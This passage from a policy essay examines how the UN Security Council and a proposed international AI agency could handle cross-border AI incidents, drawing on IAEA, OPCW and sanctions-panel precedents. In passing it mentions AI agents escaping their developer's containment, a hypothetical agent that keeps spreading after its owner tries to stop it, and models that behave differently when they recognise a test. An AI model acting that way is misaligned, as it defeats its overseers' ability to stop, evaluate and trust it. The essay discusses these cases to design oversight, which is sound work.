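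If the Council wants to order something and A is telling the truth, A has good reasons to accept the resolution and could even propose it, with wording that calls the event an accident. If A is lying, it will probably use its veto. But an honest government might also veto the resolution, because the same data centre runs secret military work or because it doesn't want foreigners reading a leading company's logs. A veto would therefore raise suspicion but wouldn't prove that A was lying.

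B would then have to rely on direct contact with A and on the Secretary-General. If B were also a permanent member, the situation would be much like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Council would be a place to present evidence, the Secretary-General might secure a short pause, and the two governments would have to agree on the rest themselves.

### What governments could settle beforehand

Most delays in the invented case come from people working out what to do. Governments could remove many of these delays in advance, so that nobody has to vote at hour 10.

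States could start by requiring AI companies to report incidents. PM&C recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within fixed time limits, and *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations in November. Similar laws in the few countries with frontier AI companies would cover most of the problem. These laws should set one deadline for telling the company's own government and another for telling the victim. But the deadlines can only start running once the company notices the incident, which took up to 54 days in the Medicare case, so companies would also have to monitor their agents more closely while they run.

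The report then has to reach someone who is available at any hour. States could add an AI incident contact to the existing directory, which would respect Vanuatu's wish for fewer overlapping channels, and the UN could run some of its tests at night with a one-hour deadline. The disarmament office shared an example message template in March 2025. A version for AI incidents might include the time, the addresses of the machines, the harm so far, a request to save the logs, and a statement that the sender is not making an accusation. Côte d'Ivoire warned in July that such templates must not slow people down, so this version should fit on one page.

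The Council could prepare for such a crisis without creating a new body. It already records its working methods in notes by its president, which all fifteen members approve in ordinary times. Under a new note, when a state reports a grave AI or cyber incident, the president would telephone both governments at once and call a closed meeting within twelve hours. Russia might object, but the note would commit members only to a phone call and a meeting, and Russia has complained that its accusers don't contact it directly.

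An agreed list of investigators would save more time. The Secretary-General's power to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use is a good precedent. The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General this task in 1987, and the Council endorsed it the following year. Any member state can ask for an investigation, no vote is needed, and governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance. The Secretary-General used this power for Syria in 2013. A similar list of computer forensics specialists could be ready for an AI incident, although they would still need permission to enter A's data centre. UNIDIR notes that the Global Mechanism's chair was assembling a pool of experts in the autumn of 2026, but to support its thematic groups, not to investigate incidents.

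A promise to pause would be the most useful of these measures and the hardest to get. States could declare that after an incident of this kind they will not retaliate for 48 hours, as long as the other government disconnects the system and preserves the evidence. They would keep the right to defend their own networks, and no state will give up self-defence against an attack that is killing people. The promise would also have to cover automatic retaliation. If B has set its systems to strike back on their own, they may hit A's data centre in the first minute, hours before B's ministers know they have a decision to make.

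## How the Council would work with an international AI agency

The Security Council employs no engineers, so those who compared logs in the invented hospital crisis would have to come from elsewhere. Plans for a strong Council role therefore usually depend on an AI agency, a proposed international body that would set standards for advanced AI, monitor compliance or verify it. The agency would bring a problem to the Council through a referral, a formal report that a state has broken its obligations or that a danger exceeds the agency's powers. No such agency exists yet, but the Council has worked with weapons inspectors since 1991, and their successes and failures are a fairly good guide to how a referral should work.

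### From Guterres's 2023 speech to the Bridgetown summit

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Two months later, at the Council's first formal meeting on AI, Guterres welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation body sets safety standards and the climate panel only reviews science, so his support left open how much power the new body would have.

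Guterres then asked a group of outside experts for advice. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN published in September 2024, proposed a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat rather than an agency. The experts concluded that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation.

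They said governments might come to need an agency if developers were close to building AI that nobody could control or contain, if AI systems appeared that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there were signs of superintelligence. Such an agency could set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their promises and coordinate emergency responses. It could also monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace and security, which is close to the Council's own job.

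The experts preferred to wait until the dangers were clearer, but they also warned that, because AI is fast and opaque, a response that begins only after a threat emerges may come too late. The escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 was at least a small example of AI that its developer had failed to contain. Governments have still not opened UN negotiations on an inspection agency.

Guterres has since asked for something looser. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called for talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. An agency could provide that oversight, but so could a network of national testing institutes. Guterres also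 asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted states to develop the framework within a year, but The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

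Governments now disagree over even a mild text on the UN's role in AI. Two days after the summit, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution that would affirm the UN's part in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for a text about discussions, and an agency with inspectors would require much more of them.

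China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a mostly Chinese group of experts, recommends a system centred on the UN and presents the proposed organisation as a Chinese contribution to AI governance. An organisation started by either China or the United States would struggle to get inspectors into the other country's data centres.

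Much may depend on who succeeds Guterres as Secretary-General, and the UN had not chosen anyone by 24 November. One candidate is Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who runs the IAEA (Idiart, *Rafael Grossi*, 2026). The IAEA is the usual model for an AI agency, but Grossi told RIA Novosti in July that he was not a great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to track what is happening in Russia, China and the United States at once, and preferred to agree minimum guarantees with the leading companies. Another candidate, Ivonne A-Baki, wants governments to regulate AI the way they regulate nuclear weapons (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026).

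### An agency that refers violations: the IAEA and Iran

The IAEA does not work for the Council. It has its own members, budget and governing board, and it sends the Council a problem only after following its own procedure. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, treat this procedure as a possible model for AI. It has four steps:

1. Inspectors who find a violation report it to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.
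2. The Board, made up of 35 states, decides by simple majority whether the state has broken its agreement. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, but nobody has a veto.
3. The Board calls on the state to put things right, and must report the violation to the IAEA's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.
4. If the state still refuses, the Board can withdraw technical help or suspend its privileges as a member. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country.

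Iran's case went through every step of this process. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two secret nuclear sites, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for years. France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried to negotiate a halt to uranium enrichment. The Board did not formally find a violation until September 2005, and it waited until February 2006 to vote on reporting Iran to the Council. The statute requires the Board to report a violation but sets no deadline. The vote was 27 to 3, with five abstentions, and all five permanent members of the Council voted in favour.

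The Council first imposed sanctions that December, more than four years after the sites became public, and tightened them until 2010. They helped bring about the July 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief.

Russia or China might have vetoed new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the negotiators of that agreement created a way to restore the old ones that no veto could block. If any state in the agreement told the Council that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. Otherwise, they returned. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution.

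The United States left the agreement in 2018. Two years later it tried to bring the sanctions back, but most of the Council replied that the United States no longer had the right to do so. Iran had begun to exceed the agreement's limits. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in violation, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in.

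On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the 30-day countdown to the return of UN sanctions on Iran. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese draft to delay the deadline also won four a week later. The sanctions formally returned at the end of the month, but without the support of Russia and China, two of the countries whose trade matters most to Iran, which called the move legally void.

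An AI agency could copy much of this. Its board could reserve seats for the United States and China, as the IAEA's does for advanced nuclear states, and still decide by majority. Majority voting would keep a permanent member from hiding a violation, though it could still veto the punishment. The rules should set a deadline for referring violations to the Council, perhaps a week after the board's finding, because a delay like the IAEA Board's over Iran would be far too long for an industry that releases new models every few months.

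The automatic return of sanctions is harder to copy. It worked because the Council had already imposed the sanctions and only had to stop suspending them. For an AI version, the Council would have to agree on penalties before anyone had broken the rules. The permanent members might accept this for a country with a few large data centres and no powerful allies, but neither the United States nor China seems likely to vote for penalties that could fall on itself.

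Without a treaty that binds states on AI as the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound Iran, an AI agency would at first have few violations to refer to the Council. It would need the power to report a danger even when nobody had broken a rule. The IAEA's statute gives it a modest version of this power by requiring it to notify the Council when its work raises questions within the Council's competence.

Israel had prepared its attack well before the Board voted, so the Board's finding probably did not cause the attack, but it gave Israel a useful justification. In a preventive crisis over AI, a finding that a rival's project was dangerous could also be used to justify an attack. The agency should therefore say what it wants the accused state to do and by when.

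### A joint investigation: chemical weapons in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. After Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under a deal between the United States and Russia, the OPCW supervised the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. Reports of chlorine attacks soon followed. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014, but its mandate only let it establish whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them.

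In August 2015 the Council unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW to fill this gap. Once the fact-finding mission had established that an attack probably involved chemicals, the joint team tried to identify the people responsible and reported to the Council. It graded its evidence from "insufficient" to "overwhelming" to show how sure it was of each conclusion.

The arrangement worked until the team reached findings that Russia opposed. In 2016 the team blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard gas. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions against Syria. That April, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and in October the team held the Syrian government responsible. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town. It vetoed three attempts to extend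 the team's mandate, one of them two days before the report came out, and the team closed in November.

The OPCW then took over the work. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers, more than the two-thirds majority they needed. In 2020 the new investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three more attacks, and a year later the members suspended Syria's right to vote. The Council never imposed sanctions for any of these attacks, but Russia could not stop the OPCW from giving the victims and other governments an official account of who was responsible.

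For AI, the best feature to copy is the separation of the two questions, much as Kastelic separates the parts of attribution. The agency could confirm which system caused the harm, and a joint team could find out who instructed it. Grading the evidence would also suit computer logs, because an attacker can forge some records more easily than others. A joint team might reasonably be "overwhelmingly" sure about the data centre and much less sure about the government's role.

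The lesson of 2017 is that the agency should have its own power to investigate from the beginning. The Council can add political weight and, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, order states to cooperate. But if a joint team depends on the Council to keep renewing its mandate, one permanent member can close it with a veto when its findings matter most.

The chemical weapons treaty also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused state would need about thirty allies to prevent it. However, no state is known to have used the procedure since the treaty entered into force in 1997. Governments may fear looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing, or fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return.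 An AI agency would do better to make some visits routine, so that sending inspectors doesn't amount to an accusation.

### The Council's own inspectors: Iraq and North Korea

The Council can also hire its own staff instead of relying on an independent agency. It did this most extensively in Iraq. In April 1991, after a coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. Sanctions would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied.

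UNSCOM had powers that no AI inspector is likely to get. It could visit any site, take any document and fly its own surveillance aircraft, and it destroyed large quantities of chemical weapons. It also made good use of indirect evidence. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but the inspectors found that it had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted to the programme in 1995. An AI agency could similarly look for purchases of chips, cooling equipment and electricity beyond what a country's declared data centres would need.

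IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years before the 1991 Gulf War but missed a secret weapons programme, partly because their mandate was limited to what Iraq declared. The agency responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each state chooses whether to accept it.

UNSCOM's work ended in December 1998, when its inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes. Newspapers reported within weeks that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq's leaders. Iraq kept inspectors out for nearly four years. UNSCOM had relied on staff whom governments lent and paid, so the Council's replacement body employed its inspectors directly.

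Spying would be an even greater worry with AI than with nuclear inspections, because an inspector could carry away a trained model on a few portable drives and might be able to memorize a clever training method. American and Chinese companies would each assume that some inspectors worked for the other country's intelligence services. There is also no obvious way to repeat the bargain of 1991, when Iraq accepted inspections because it had lost a war.

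The Council's panel of experts on North Korea is a more modest precedent and more relevant to cyber operations. The Council created the panel in June 2009, after North Korea's second nuclear test, to report on how countries were carrying out the sanctions. It had seven experts, later eight, and never had access to North Korea. It worked from satellite images, shipping records, company documents and whatever governments chose to share. Its reports named ships, banks and individuals that helped North Korea evade sanctions.

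The panel also investigated hacking, and in March 2024 it reported on 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, which it valued at about $3 billion. Experts working for the Council have therefore already examined a state's cyber operations in detail without its consent or access to its computers.

The panel depended on a yearly vote. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. The experts had been examining reports that North Korea was sending Russia weapons for the war in Ukraine. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team. It has published detailed reports, including one on North Korean hacking, but neither Russia nor China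 takes part, so both find its conclusions easier to dismiss.

Whether a body's mandate expires unless renewed therefore matters more than almost anything else in the design, because one permanent member can veto either a renewal or a decision to close the body. Governments that want AI experts at the Council should ask for a mandate with no end date, or at least a long one. Russia, China and the United States all know this, so they would probably bargain harder over the end date than over the experts' tasks.

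### What the agency could check

The value of a referral depends on the facts behind it, and AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful because it can help explain why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

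The main practical difference is that nuclear inspectors have a physical material to track. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors measure the material, seal it and check later that none is missing. AI has no equivalent quantity, because the number of chips a dangerous model needs keeps falling and nobody can count the copies of a finished one. Guterres told the Council in 2023 that AI tools can move around the world leaving very little trace. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because it is so hard to control how the technology spreads.

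MIRI's draft agreement concentrates on chips because computing hardware is the closest thing AI has to uranium. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are visible from space. An agency could keep a register of chips, count them during visits and compare the totals with the makers' sales records. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a film recommendation service, so a correct count shows only what a country could do with them.

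**Large training runs** are harder to check because inspectors have to find out what the chips computed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a full record of the run, and inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen steps to see whether the results matched the snapshots. A developer who had secretly trained a different model would have to forge a record that passed these checks.

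More recent work combines several methods, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices. If governments signed a treaty now, the agency would therefore have to rely at first on inspectors, paperwork and informants.

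Informants may be more useful than the devices for some time. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate, and Wasil and colleagues recount how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. They also note that the United States rejected inspections for that treaty partly because they might reveal companies' secrets. AI companies would object to inspections for the same reason.

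**Model evaluations**, which test what a finished model can do, would be more informative to the Council than a count of chips. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on simulated company networks, which shows that a government body can do this work. An agency could check the results by having a second country's institute repeat the test. Evaluations have two serious problems: the agency has to know that the company is using the same model it tested, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. As with software flaws, the Council should probably receive the agency's conclusions without the details of its methods.

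**Incident reports** are the work an agency could start soonest. They would require only a duty to report and staff on call at all hours to read the messages, not new chips or secret inspections. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. Governments created a duty to report nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, after the Soviet Union had said nothing in public for more than two days. A state must now warn the IAEA and any country that the radiation might reach.

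The IAEA also rates the severity of nuclear events on a scale from zero to seven, and a similar scale would answer Bengio's request for a common definition of an AI incident. A test agent that strays into a foreign website and leaves might be rated one. An agent that keeps spreading after its owner tries to stop it would be rated near the top and reported to the Council the same day. Reports won't include what a company has failed to notice or a government wants to hide, but the victim's records would provide a partial check.

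### An agency in the middle of a crisis

The IAEA's work in Ukraine is the best precedent for an agency that acts during a confrontation, not just after it. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. Both sides then accused each other of shelling it. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi led a team to the plant that September, left inspectors there, and briefed the Council within days. In May 2023 he gave the Council five principles for preventing an accident, beginning with a ban on attacks on or from the plant.

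None of this needed a resolution, which Russia could have vetoed. Ukraine and Russia had different reasons for letting the inspectors in, but neither wanted a nuclear disaster. The inspectors, who worked for neither army, reported regularly on the plant's condition, and everyone could check the two governments' statements against those reports. They didn't end the fighting or say who had fired each shell.

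An AI agency could play a similar part in a cross-border accident. Its director should be able to alert the Council without waiting for a board vote, because 35 governments could not realistically vote in the middle of the night. Like a victim's letter to the Council, the alert should not yet assign blame, and the same promise of a meeting within twelve hours could apply to it. Grossi's team took about six months to reach Zaporizhzhia, but the hospitals in the hypothetical case needed help on the first night. To help that quickly, the agency would need standing permission to contact company engineers directly, and no international inspectorate is known to have such access to AI companies.

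### If a permanent member refuses

Permanent members have accepted foreign inspectors before. Under the first of the START treaties on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors monitored certain facilities in each other's countries day and night, checking every vehicle large enough to hide a missile. Russia halted inspections under the latest of these treaties in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The inspections depended on both governments' consent, and no outside body could restore them.

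If the United States or China refused to admit an AI agency's inspectors, referring the matter to the Council would lead to a public debate and then, most likely, a veto. Other governments could still restrict access to their markets. The UN's expert group noted that countries enforce the international aviation body's safety standards this way. It also described the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering without a treaty and damages a country's reputation with banks if it refuses to follow them.

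Some leaders already want to use this kind of pressure on AI companies. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron said companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders signed that declaration. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley wanted small states to have a "kill switch" that would cut off a model in an emergency. She said this "has to be a condition of the sale", allAfrica reports.

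Governments could require an agency's certificate before buying a company's AI services. If the European Union, India and Brazil refused to buy from any company that had shut out inspectors, the company would lose a great deal of money, and no Security Council veto could block their refusal. Washington might retaliate with tariffs, though, and the boycott would have little effect on a military project that sells nothing abroad.

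### Who would do what

The agency would do most of the work in ordinary times, and the Council would matter only when governments were in conflict or refused to cooperate.

| Task | AI agency | Security Council | What has a precedent | What has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | Counts chips, visits data centres, checks the tests of national institutes | Receives a yearly briefing | IAEA inspections and the START missile inspections | Proving what chips computed without exposing a company's secrets |
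| Incident reports | Takes reports at any hour, grades them and warns the states affected | Receives only the gravest | Early warning of nuclear accidents | A worldwide duty on AI companies to report near misses |
| Cyber crisis | Alerts the Council, then compares the company's logs with the victim's | Calls both governments, asks for a pause and orders them to keep evidence | The IAEA at Zaporizhzhia and the joint team on Syria | Neutral findings within hours, from inside a private company |
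| Refusal to comply | Decides by majority that a state has broken its promises, and refers it | Imposes sanctions or lets suspended ones return | Iran, from 2006 to 2025 | Council sanctions against a permanent member |

Governments could build these parts separately. Incident reporting requires the least trust and could begin without a treaty, since national laws could require all reports to go to one office. Routine monitoring would need an agreement that included at least the United States and China.

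The agency would also have to persuade the Council to believe its findings. In the months before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, UN inspectors made several hundred visits, found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and asked for more time. The United States and the United Kingdom trusted their own intelligence, which was wrong, and invaded. An AI agency would face the same difficulty in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, because each government would probably think its own spies and AI experts knew more than the inspectors did.
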